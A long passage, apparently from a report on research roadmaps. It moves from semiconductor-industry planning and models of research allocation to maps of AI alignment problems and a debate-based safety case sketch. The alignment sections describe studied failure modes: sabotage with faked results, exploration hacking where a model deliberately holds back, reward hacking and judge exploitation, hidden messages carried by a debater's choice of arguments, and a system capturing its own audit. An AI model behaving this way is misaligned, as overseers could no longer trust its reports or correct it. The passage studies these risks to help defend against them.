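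SEMATECH's fees also favoured large companies. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so the smallest companies paid more than 1 percent and the largest paid less. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford to join. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had turned from developing manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment makers.

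However, Intel had advantages besides its influence over the roadmap. Most personal computers used its processors, and those sales paid for its factories. Intel was also willing to depart from the industry's plans when they didn't suit it, as it did with 157-nanometre lithography.

### Too little long-term research

It is easier to raise money for a problem with a deadline in three years than for one that may matter in fifteen. The roadmap covered both, but companies had strong reasons to concentrate on the next generation. After the 1994 edition, the industry found it was spending too little on long-term research.

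According to figures from the National Academies symposium in 2001, the industry was spending nearly $100 million a year on university research. Worldwide chip sales were about $200 billion, and companies spent about 15 percent of that on research and development. University research therefore received well under 1 percent of research and development spending, even counting only the American companies' share.

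In the late 1990s chipmakers, their suppliers and the US Defense Department set up university centres for longer-term research. But the centres worked largely on problems within CMOS, such as chip design and wiring. This work was useful, since CMOS would last for many more years, but it did little to find a successor.

The roadmap was probably not the main cause of the shortage. Khan reports that basic research has largely moved out of the chip industry's corporate laboratories. Doering said that as these laboratories shrank, universities had to develop ideas further before companies could use them. Federal support for basic research was also falling. These changes would have reduced long-term research even without a roadmap, and the roadmap at least helped planners notice the gap.

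Mowery raised a different concern, that a consensus could suppress "less orthodox alternatives". This is much harder to check than the cost of building wafer equipment too early, because projects that researchers decide not to propose rarely leave a record.

### Why the ITRS ended

A shared roadmap was most useful when many chipmakers bought from many suppliers and could not easily see one another's plans. By 2015, new factories had become so expensive that few companies could afford them. Scalise described this trend in 2001, when many companies were already replacing their own factories with foundries, which make chips that other companies design. By one count, the number of companies manufacturing at the leading edge fell from 29 in 2001 to 8 by 2015.

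Companies that stopped making the most advanced chips had less reason to help plan the next generation, and members left the roadmap. The remaining members also needed it less. An equipment maker with only a few large customers can discuss its plans with each one privately, and those customers may not want their rivals to know theirs.

Chips had also become more varied. In the early roadmaps, memory chips could set the pace for almost everyone. By the 2010s, a phone chip had to save battery power and work with radios and cameras, while a data-centre chip had to process as much information as power and cooling limits allowed. In its last edition, the ITRS committee reorganised the roadmap around whole systems and their components as well as smaller transistors. The Semiconductor Industry Association then ended its sponsorship.

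Chipmakers continued to introduce new generations of chips without the ITRS. TSMC, the largest foundry, began volume production of its "7-nanometre" chips in 2018, "5-nanometre" in 2020, "3-nanometre" in 2022 and "2-nanometre" in 2025. This suggests that a few large companies can coordinate with their suppliers without a shared public plan, though the many smaller chipmakers of 1992 might not have managed it.

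The most advanced AI also comes from a few companies, which might coordinate their safety research in private. Independent researchers and funders would then struggle to learn which alignment problems these companies were already working on, so a public map could help them even if the companies didn't need it.

### Current chip roadmaps

The IRDS, which replaced the ITRS, starts from applications such as data centres and mobile devices and works back to the components they need. In 2023 the SRC published a separate roadmap for Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT), with federal funding and contributions from about 300 people. Advanced packaging connects several chips so closely that they can work almost like a single chip, which improves performance without requiring smaller transistors.

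The MAPT roadmap built on a 2021 plan in which the SRC and the Semiconductor Industry Association called for an extra $3.4 billion a year in federal research funding. Its second edition came out in 2025, and the industry published a list of research priorities that October.

These newer documents are written for governments and universities as well as suppliers. In 1994 the roadmap's coordinators tried to keep technical judgements separate from the politics of funding. That is harder when the organisations that write a roadmap also use it to ask for public money, because they have a reason to emphasise problems that government funding could solve.

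### Conditions that helped the roadmap work

The history of the chip industry suggests that its roadmap was most useful under these conditions:

- Many companies depended on one another's timing, and a delay by any supplier could hold up the rest.
- Engineers agreed on how to measure progress, even if they disagreed about how to achieve it.
- Most of the industry used the same basic technology, and the roadmap became harder to write once products diverged.
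- Companies could cooperate without giving up their main advantages. They shared research on equipment and materials but still competed in manufacturing and products, and the 1984 law reduced their legal risk.
- Somebody could pay for the missing work. SEMATECH had a large budget for equipment, but the 1994 roadmap's call for research on new devices had nothing comparable behind it.
- Companies were free to ignore the dates. This let them move faster than planned in the late 1990s, although suppliers who had trusted the schedule sometimes paid for it.

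## Models of parallel research, dependencies and lock-in

A research plan can be wrong about which results a goal requires, how likely each is to be achieved and how long it will take. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how to divide effort under this uncertainty. The models leave out most of what happens in a real laboratory, so their numbers are not real-world estimates. The models are useful because they show which facts a funding decision depends on.

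### Dependency maps as graphs

A dependency map is a directed graph, which is a set of points linked by arrows. Each point stands for a result, and an arrow from one result to another means that the second depends on the first. The arrows must not form a loop, because then none of the results in the loop could be obtained first.

Planners also have to distinguish "and" points, which require everything that leads to them, from "or" points, which require only one of the things that lead to them. A new exposure machine is an "and" point because it needs a light source, a mask and a resist. A feature size that chipmakers could reach with either immersion or 157-nanometre light is an "or" point. If planners mistake an "or" for an "and", funders pay for results they could do without, while the opposite mistake may lead funders to drop something essential.

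People also use the same arrow between research tasks to show three different relations. The strongest is a logical dependency, where one result is impossible or useless without another. The next is a useful order of work, where researchers could start with either task but would save money by doing one first, for example by running a cheap test before an expensive one. The weakest is ease of progress, where one piece of work makes another easier but isn't necessary for it. Only a logical dependency means that later work would be wasted if the earlier work failed. Interpretability could be related to the oversight of AI systems in any of these three ways, and funders should act differently in each case.

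The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest, and it sets the earliest date for reaching the goal. Suppose a goal requires both A, which takes four years, and B, which takes three. If researchers can work on both at the same time, reaching the goal takes four years, and finishing B sooner doesn't change that. If B cannot start until A is finished, reaching the goal takes seven years, and shortening either task by a year brings the goal a year closer.

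Planning becomes harder when nobody knows how long the tasks will take. Suppose two independent tasks run in parallel, and each is equally likely to take two years or four, so each takes three on average. A goal that needs both tasks (an "and" goal) takes three and a half years on average, because at least one task is slow three times out of four. A goal that needs only one (an "or" goal) takes two and a half on average. Planners who use the average task times will therefore be too optimistic about "and" goals and too pessimistic about "or" goals. The low-k insulators that kept slipping on the chip roadmap were an "and" goal, since they required a new material and several new processes.

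### A worked example

Research can also fail completely, so a funder needs to consider chances of success as well as dates. Suppose a goal is reached if projects A and B both succeed, or if project C succeeds. Their chances are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and all three are independent. The route through A and B then has a chance of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The goal is missed only if both routes fail, so the chance of reaching it is

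1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44

A funder can afford to raise one project's chance of success by ten percentage points. The middle column below shows how much this adds to the chance of reaching the goal. In the right-hand column, there is also a 0.3 chance that A and B both rest on a false assumption that C does not share.

| | All independent | A and B may share a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
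| Chance of reaching the goal | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Gain from ten points on A | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Gain from ten points on B | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Gain from ten points on C | 0.070 | 0.079 |

C is the least likely project to succeed, but improving it raises the overall chance of success most. An improvement to B matters only if A succeeds and C fails, which has a chance of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. An improvement to C matters whenever the route through A and B fails, which has a chance of 0.7.

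If the shared assumption is false, only C can work. The chance of reaching the goal falls to 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.37, and C becomes more valuable compared with B.

Ten points may cost more on one project than on another. In the first case, B is the better choice if the same money would raise B by at least one and a half times as many points as it would raise C. In the second case, it would have to raise B by more than twice as many points as C.

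The second case treats 0.6 and 0.5 as the chances if the assumption is true. If researchers had instead allowed for the risk that it is false when making these estimates, the chance of reaching the goal would be about 0.54. This is higher than if the projects were independent, because A and B would tend to succeed together. Anyone who puts estimates on a dependency map should therefore record which assumptions they take for granted.

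### Running rival projects in parallel

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied how many competing projects the US Air Force should fund at once, and developed the argument further in a 1961 article. Nelson concluded that running several projects may be most efficient during the early, cheap stages of development. The case for this is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, does not know which approach is best, and can build prototypes for much less than the whole system would cost. Lithography met the first two conditions, but continuing to develop several candidate technologies was expensive.

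A simplified calculation shows why the number of projects should vary. If each project has an independent chance p of success, then adding one more to n existing projects raises the chance that at least one succeeds by

p × (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose success is worth ten times the cost of one project, so that a project is worth adding if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.1. If each project has a 0.7 chance of succeeding, the second adds 0.21 but the third only 0.06, so the funder should run two. If each has a 0.3 chance, the fourth still adds slightly more than 0.1, so the funder should run four. If each has a 0.05 chance, even the first is not worth its cost.

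*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) likewise found that it pays to support more approaches when success is worth more and each approach is less likely to work. It also found that combining parallel projects with later attempts gives higher profits, because a funder can wait for some results before paying for more work.

Running projects in parallel helps considerably less when they share an assumption. If four independent projects each have a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.76. If all four also depend on an assumption that has a 0.3 chance of being false, that falls to 0.53. Adding more projects of the same kind could never raise it above 0.7, so the funder would do better to look for one that does not need the assumption.

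### Which option to try first

When a funder can pay for only one project at a time, the order of the projects matters. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) considers an organisation that wants a cheaper way to make a product and has two technologies to investigate, of which it will use at most one. The interest rate is 10 percent per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
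| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 (chance 0.2) or 0 (chance 0.8) |
| Value if it is the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |

The organisation should investigate omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer and has a higher average saving. If omega succeeds, the organisation can stop without paying for alpha; otherwise, alpha is still available. This plan is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. The difference is small here, but most people would guess that starting with alpha is better.

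Weitzman's general solution gives each option a "reservation price", the guaranteed reward that would make the organisation indifferent between accepting it and paying to investigate the option. By Weitzman's formula, this is about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. The organisation should investigate options in descending order of reservation price, and stop once it has found a reward that exceeds the reservation price of every remaining option.

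Very good outcomes raise an option's reservation price because they could end the search. Poor outcomes do not affect it, since the organisation can ignore them and try something else. Risky options with large possible rewards are therefore often worth trying early.

The least likely option should not always go first. If every option would achieve the same goal and delay does no harm, Weitzman's rule is to start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose one method has a 0.2 chance of success and costs $1 million, while another has a 0.6 chance and costs $4 million. Trying the cheaper method first costs $4.2 million on average, compared with $4.4 million for the opposite order. The chance that at least one works is 0.68 in either order.

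The rule assumes that the options are independent and that there is time to try them all. If the organisation could investigate only one technology, it should choose alpha. Weitzman notes that a deadline similarly favours safer options. Alignment researchers who expect to have time for only one serious attempt would therefore have less reason to begin with a long shot.

If the options are related, Weitzman thinks that, other things being equal, it is probably better to start with one whose result reveals a lot about the others. For example, a small test of the assumption shared by A and B could be worth running before either project, even though neither project logically depends on the test.

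### Lock-in under increasing returns

Weitzman's searcher can return to any option later at the same cost. In practice, a method often improves as more people use it, while its neglected rivals fall behind. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) analyses this situation with an early version of a model that became well known after its publication in 1989.

In Arthur's model, people arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each earlier adoption of a technology also makes it more valuable to the next person. Somebody who prefers A will choose B anyway if

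B's lead in adoptions > natural preference for A / gain from each adoption

If the preference is worth 20 and each adoption adds 2, everyone chooses B once it is more than ten adoptions ahead, so its lead can only grow. One technology is certain to win eventually, but which one depends on who happened to arrive early. With diminishing returns, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, and both survive.

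The worse option may also win. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and A pays 10 plus 1 for each earlier adoption of A, while B pays 8 plus 3 for each earlier adoption of B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After ten adoptions A pays 20, whereas B would pay 38 if those ten people had chosen it. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 would have persuaded the first person to choose B, but persuading the eleventh would take more than 12.

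Arthur's results depend on the strong assumptions that each person chooses only once and that nobody considers how their choice will affect later ones. A research funder can look ahead and support the less popular method while this is still cheap. But the funder would have to know that B could improve faster than A, which is hard to establish when few people have used B. Arthur later showed that people's expectations about one another's choices can also make lock-in worse, which is a risk for any published map that predicts which method will win.

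### How researchers divide themselves between methods

Research methods probably have increasing returns at first, while their users build tools and train students, and diminishing returns later, when the best ideas are taken. The philosopher of science Kitcher considers both possibilities in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They agree that one method is more promising than another, so they all use it and never find the answer.

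In the simpler version, a method's chance of success rises quickly as the first researchers join and then levels off at a maximum p. With n researchers, the chance is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how much each person adds. Kitcher also assumes that at most one method can work. The table uses this formula for 100 researchers, with maximum chances of 0.6 and 0.3 and k = 0.1.

| Division of researchers | Better method | Other method | Chance of success |
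|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 100 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Best division | 53 | 47 | 0.894 |
| Each seeks a personal prize | 68 | 32 | 0.887 |

In the last row, the researchers want to win a prize for finding the structure, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some switch to the less promising method because it has fewer competitors. The resulting division of researchers between the methods is nearly the best possible, even though nobody planned it.

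This fails if a method needs a critical mass of people to make much progress. In Kitcher's second version, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose the maximum chances are still 0.6 and 0.3, but each method needs 30 people to reach them. If all 100 researchers use the better method, each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. Somebody who switched alone would have only about a 0.1 percent chance, so nobody switches. If 30 people switched together, each would have a 1 percent chance. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving a whole team at once. A funder could do the same with one large grant, while many small grants might achieve nothing.

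In Kitcher's model, researchers know how many people are using each method, which real researchers often do not know. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens without this knowledge in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*. They simulated 500 scientists at random positions on a 35-by-35-unit surface whose opposite edges were joined. Each scientist chose between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people, and could see only what others within a certain distance were doing.

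With full information, more than half of the scientists chose the harder project, which was close to the best division between the two projects. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier one, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. With such limited visibility, each scientist saw only a few of the people already working on the easier project and so overestimated how much one more would add.

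Muldoon and Weisberg also let the scientists disagree about how hard the projects were. The disagreement had a smaller effect in most of their simulations, moving 1 to 12 percent of the 500 scientists to the wrong project. The simulations support a modest role for a shared map, since a public record of who is working on what could reveal neglected projects even if nobody agreed on which project was best.

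### When shared results end a search too early

Information about results may be less helpful. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled a group of scientists who compare two treatments, A and B. They know that A succeeds half the time, but they don't know whether B's success rate is 0.501 or 0.499. In each round, every scientist uses their favoured treatment 1,000 times, then updates their beliefs from their own results and those of their neighbours. If everyone stops using B, they learn nothing more about it, so the search ends even if B is better.

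Zollman found that groups agreed faster when everyone saw all the results, but were more likely to agree on the better treatment when each scientist saw only two neighbours' results. If treatment B is better, it produces on average only one extra success in 1,000 trials, while luck typically shifts the number of successes by about 16, so an unlucky run can make B look worse. If everyone sees that run, they may all give up on B, whereas in a less connected group some scientists keep testing it.

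Zollman concluded that a scientific community needs "transient diversity", meaning that its members should disagree for long enough to test the alternatives, but not forever. Stubbornness can also preserve this diversity. But when Zollman modeled scientists who were both stubborn and poorly informed, they often failed to agree at all.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of parameter values and found that the benefit of sharing less usually disappeared. With ten scientists, the benefit was under 2 percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51 and undetectable at 0.525 or above. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original rate of 0.501, fully connected groups chose correctly 99.12 percent of the time and less connected groups 100 percent, but the fully connected groups took about 20 rounds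 on average and the less connected groups 1,977.

Restricting communication therefore helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data and almost equal options. Some alignment research may fit this description, but Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities the model represents. Even for hard problems, they prefer ways to keep options under study without hiding evidence, such as encouraging some researchers to test unpopular options or demanding more data before anyone abandons an option. In a related model by Zollman and Erich Kummerfeld, sharing everything worked better once scientists regularly tried the option they thought was worse.

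The need for transient diversity was more robust, as it held in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discussed. Pöyhönen (2017) used a different kind of model in *Value of cognitive diversity in science* and also found that diversity helped only when problems were hard enough.

Zollman's main historical example has held up less well. In the usual account, a 1954 study by the physician Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, and doctors abandoned the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. They returned to it only after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the responsible bacterium about thirty years later.

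Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Earlier scientists had suspected the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Treatments that reduced stomach acid also seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues doubt that another historical case in which sharing too much information ended a search will be easy to find. Rosenstock and colleagues mention two experiments with some evidence for a similar effect, so the danger may be real, but the case for hiding results is weak.

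### Dependency graphs in mathematics

Explicit dependency graphs work especially well in mathematics. For a large proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, mathematicians often write a plan that divides the theorem into smaller results, called lemmas, and shows which ones depend on which. One person can use a lemma before another has proved it, because later steps rely only on its exact statement. If the lemma turns out to be false, the graph shows which results to reconsider.

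AI systems now use the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates many AI agents on research problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It also discusses LeanMarathon, which uses a dependency graph to coordinate work on machine-checked proofs, and Danus, which stores approved claims with their proofs and dependencies.

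Before Colosseum draws its graph, its agents explore several strategies and look for flaws in each. A "readiness gate" then checks whether one strategy is stable enough to divide into parts. Difficult lemmas may remain, but their statements must be precise, and no open question should be likely to change the overall argument.

Once a strategy passes, the system divides the proof into sections and records which sections depend on others. Agents work on independent sections in parallel and start each remaining section when the ones it needs are finished. A reviewer checks every section. If one fails, the agents retry it without discarding finished work elsewhere. A final check covers the whole proof. If the strategy has failed, the system abandons the dependency graph and goes back to exploring.

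Using this method and two of Google's Gemini models, Colosseum solved 71 percent of the problems in a benchmark of research-level proofs. The score reflects the whole system, including its many parallel attempts and critiques, not just the dependency graph.

The graph is much more useful when people or machines can reliably check its parts. If a proof has 20 sections, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being correct, the whole proof has only about a 36 percent chance of being correct. A Lean proof avoids this problem because the computer checks every step, although people must still check that the formal statement means what they intended.

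Colosseum also works with proofs in ordinary language, which are harder to check. Lin and colleagues warn that sections can look correct individually but fail together, for example because they use a term differently. They also note that several attempts can agree because they share the same error.

Alignment researchers face a harder version of this problem. They have no exact definition of a model that hides nothing, and no checker that could confirm that a model meets it. A project that relies on an earlier alignment result may therefore inherit an unnoticed error, even if the dependency map correctly shows that reliance.

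## Existing maps of alignment subproblems

Alignment researchers have been drawing maps of their field since at least 2017. Most of these maps consist of boxes and lines, but what the lines mean depends on what is in the boxes:

| What the boxes contain | What a line means | What a funder can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | One topic is part of another | Which projects are related |
| Beliefs | One belief makes another more or less likely | Why researchers disagree |
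| Results | One result requires another | Which missing results block a goal |

Only maps of results are dependency maps. Two recent attempts at one, from 2025 and 2026, show how difficult they are to draw.

### Early maps of topics and beliefs

Richard Mallah's landscape of AI safety research, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, arranged research topics in a tree. It helped people find related work but did not show whether progress on one topic depended on progress on another.

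In 2019 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, presented a tree that started from the goal "make AI go well". Its main branches were making AI competent, making it aligned and coping with its effects on society. Around the end of 2020, a revised version placed alignment under the broader heading of delegation. The revision followed an argument by Andrew Critch and David Krueger that AI systems could each serve their own user faithfully and still cause a catastrophe through their interactions.

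Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that aligning one system with one person was a more clearly defined technical problem, and that solving it would help with the wider one. The disagreement was partly about whether one problem depended on the other, which the tree could not show because its lines meant only that one problem was part of another.

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Shah mapped disputed hypotheses about AI, such as the claim that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own. Arrows showed how each hypothesis affects others or the case for a research agenda. From 2021 the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project extended this map and worked towards attaching probabilities to it. Such a map can show why two well-informed funders support different work, but not which problems either needs solved first.

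### Finding subproblems with a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers normally write them for systems they expect to use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also sketches them for AI systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe. The points where these arguments fail become a list of research problems.

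*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's alignment team, explains the method. The team starts with a headline claim, for example that a model is safe to use on a certain range of problems. It asks what would have to be true for the claim to hold, then asks the same question about each answer. It stops when it reaches problems specific enough for somebody to prove or test, and tries to fund several attempts at each.

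UK AISI adopted this method because the most useful project often depends on what other people are doing, and researchers find these connections hard to see. They tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter just as much. In 2024 the institute described the purpose of the sketches as mapping uncertainties, open problems and current techniques, and it never expected them to prove that a system was safe.

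### How debate works

The institute's most detailed alignment sketch concerns debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a weaker judge, who may be a person, and training rewards the system the judge believes. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it is easy to settle, so the judge doesn't need to solve the original problem.

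*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a software library, and they eventually disagree about which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without reading the rest of the program.

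The 2018 proposal included a proof that an efficient judge could settle extremely hard problems this way, but only if the debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what can go wrong when their computing power is limited. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts so that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. The honest debater then cannot show the judge where the argument fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

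In prover-estimator debate, a prover called Alice breaks a claim into parts, and an estimator called Bob gives each part a probability. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins, because Alice cannot show that his doubts are mistaken. The disadvantage is that the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not change the conclusion. Otherwise, Bob can defeat it even if it is correct.

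### From the top claim to the gaps

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research for its developer in an offline data centre. The developer sends the agent a question, and it works for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. The agent returns something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as faked results.

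The top claim is that the agent will not cause an unacceptable outcome. It rests on four others, all of which must hold:

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that good, efficient players exist, and signs that training found them | Showing that the agent is not holding back |
| Good play means correct answers, with few errors | A proof about the rules, and tests of human judges | Evidence about stability and human error |
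| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training through debates about the agent's work | Uses where even one error is too many |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Limits on what the agent can do between resets | Ruling out slow sabotage and coordination across resets |

The first claim leads to a problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its training would appear finished even though it could debate much better.

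One test could be to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's score barely falls, that is some evidence that Bob was already playing as well as he could. The sketch also treats it as evidence that Alice was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of reliable tests a major gap. They say it is "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main obstacle here, and they leave the evidence box for that claim empty.

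The second claim is difficult because nobody can check the agent's answers directly. The sketch therefore compares debate with an ideal process in which a judge assesses every argument and counterargument. That process would take far too many resources to run, but if it is reliable and debate gives nearly the same answers, then debate is reliable too.

That leaves the question of whether the ideal process is reliable. Judges may share biases, and some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project will work, may be hard to defend step by step. The argument must also be stable, and the evidence box for stability is empty as well.

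For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. If the agent takes 2,000 actions between resets and 0.1 percent are bad, it takes two bad actions on average. That might be acceptable if sabotage requires twenty bad actions, but not if it requires only one. The sketch therefore applies only to low-stakes uses, where a few errors do little damage.

The top claim is true only if all four claims are, but researchers don't have to work on them in order. Someone studying exploration hacking can assume that the debate rules are sound, and someone studying the debate rules can assume that exploration hacking has been prevented. UK AISI says that most of its open problems are modular in this way, and that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using the existing problems alone.

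The first two claims are still linked. Buhl and colleagues point out that thorough exploration is much less useful if training rewards the wrong thing, since the model may find better ways to fool the judge. A funder could support both kinds of work at once, but should not count a solution to exploration hacking as a gain in safety until there is evidence that the rewards are right.

Debate may also turn out to be the wrong method. Pfau expects a sketch based on a different oversight method to lead to many of the same subproblems. One reader of the institute's agenda, who did not expect debate to succeed, agreed that many of them would be useful anyway. Writing a second sketch around another method would test Pfau's expectation, and funders could then favour the problems that appear in both sketches.

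### What later research did to the gaps

The sketch came out in May 2025, and researchers have since worked on several of its gaps. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate before the proof was public, and an early version of that proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could keep the overall approach, but anyone who had built on the original theorem would have needed to recheck their work.

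*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) then gave better rules for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing Alice by checking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single wrongly counted paper could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob can object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

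This saves a great deal of work in long arguments. In a five-level argument like the first example, Bob has at least about a one in 1,000 chance of exposing a lie in each debate, so a few thousand debates would probably be enough, even though the full argument has about 9.5 billion branches.

Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions but has no known structure. Cleverer rules of this type therefore cannot close the gap in the sketch. Researchers can instead show that the arguments they care about are stable, or they can study human judgement and use what they learn.

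#### Judges and training

The evidence about judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while questioning a single AI adviser did not help. When groups of judges decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Even after these improvements, the judges were wrong very often, considering that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

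Debate improved the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3 to about 79 percent, although the drop could be due to chance. These results matter for the sketch because its agent would learn from a simulated human judge. A good simulation might behave more like the people in this experiment than like these models, but that would need to be tested.

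In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. Without debate, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent.

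But the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing at length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of exploitation by default. They could detect it because they had the correct answers, which the developer in the sketch would not have.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a more basic concern about the first claim. Proofs about debate usually show that a judge could check a correct answer, but not that training will teach a model to produce one. The paper therefore argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight.

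#### Gaps the sketch missed or understated

Correct answers may not be enough for safety. Holland, Zhu and Xue show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a debater can win while using its choice of arguments to convey something else. In their mathematical example, each round conveys very little, but the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Buhl and colleagues had listed the gap between honesty and alignment as an open problem, and this result gives researchers one specific part of it to work on.

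*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a group that included three of the sketch's four authors, identifies a problem that was not on the sketch's list. It considers ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe. Together they look like strong evidence, but the evidence is much weaker if all ten share an assumption that might be false. Debate and similar methods have no good way to combine such related evidence. An argument that looks complete can therefore omit a subproblem as well as leave listed ones unsolved.

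Bowkis and colleagues also list dividing resources between research directions as a task that people judge unreliably. Anyone who draws a map to guide funding faces the same difficulty.

Safety engineers have a different objection. Feakins and colleagues argue that most alignment safety cases focus on the decision to deploy a finished system, while engineers in other industries develop safety cases throughout a system's life. An aircraft engine is safe because of many decisions made during its design, and final tests provide only part of the evidence that it is safe.

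This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which relies heavily on training, than to safety cases based on testing alone. But the sketch still starts with a chosen kind of system and covers how to make it safe, so it can't include the earlier decision not to build a model whose reasoning is especially hard to read. A map drawn this way will tend to miss problems that developers could avoid instead of solving.

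The amount of detail in a map can also mislead funders. UK AISI warns that its broader research agenda covers some areas, including debate, in more detail because its own teams and collaborators have worked on them, not because they are more important.

### A graph of open problems

In 2026 Gunnar Zarncke tried to map the whole alignment field instead of one method. The alignment researchers Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett had complained that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Zarncke wanted to know whether existing research agendas might together cover the problem.

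The result had two parts. A table matched research agendas to open problems and recorded the type of evidence each had produced, such as theory, simulations or experiments. A graph then showed how the problems depended on one another. To draw it, Zarncke restated each problem as a proposition that could be true or false, which he called a bridge. There were 13 in the table, including these:

| Open problem | What has to be true |
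|---|---|
| Value learning | The evidence identifies a stable intended goal, not just good behaviour in training |
| Value referents | It stays clear whose interests count as technology and concepts change |
| Corrigibility | People can still correct the system when it is under pressure |
| Audit independence | The system has not captured the process that checks it |
| Deployment safety | An accepted safety case means that the system really is safe |

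Restating the problems this way revealed that researchers had been treating some distinct problems as one. For example, Zarncke separated audit independence from corrigibility because one component can pass a check while another controls the system.

The graph used red arrows where one proposition logically entailed another, and black arrows where propositions combined to support another. Zarncke wrote part of it in Lean, with help from an AI model. Lean checks only whether conclusions follow from assumptions, and most of the bridges were assumptions. One was that a system with "correction integrity" preserves its "correction operator". A Lean proof can use that statement without showing that its terms describe any real AI system.

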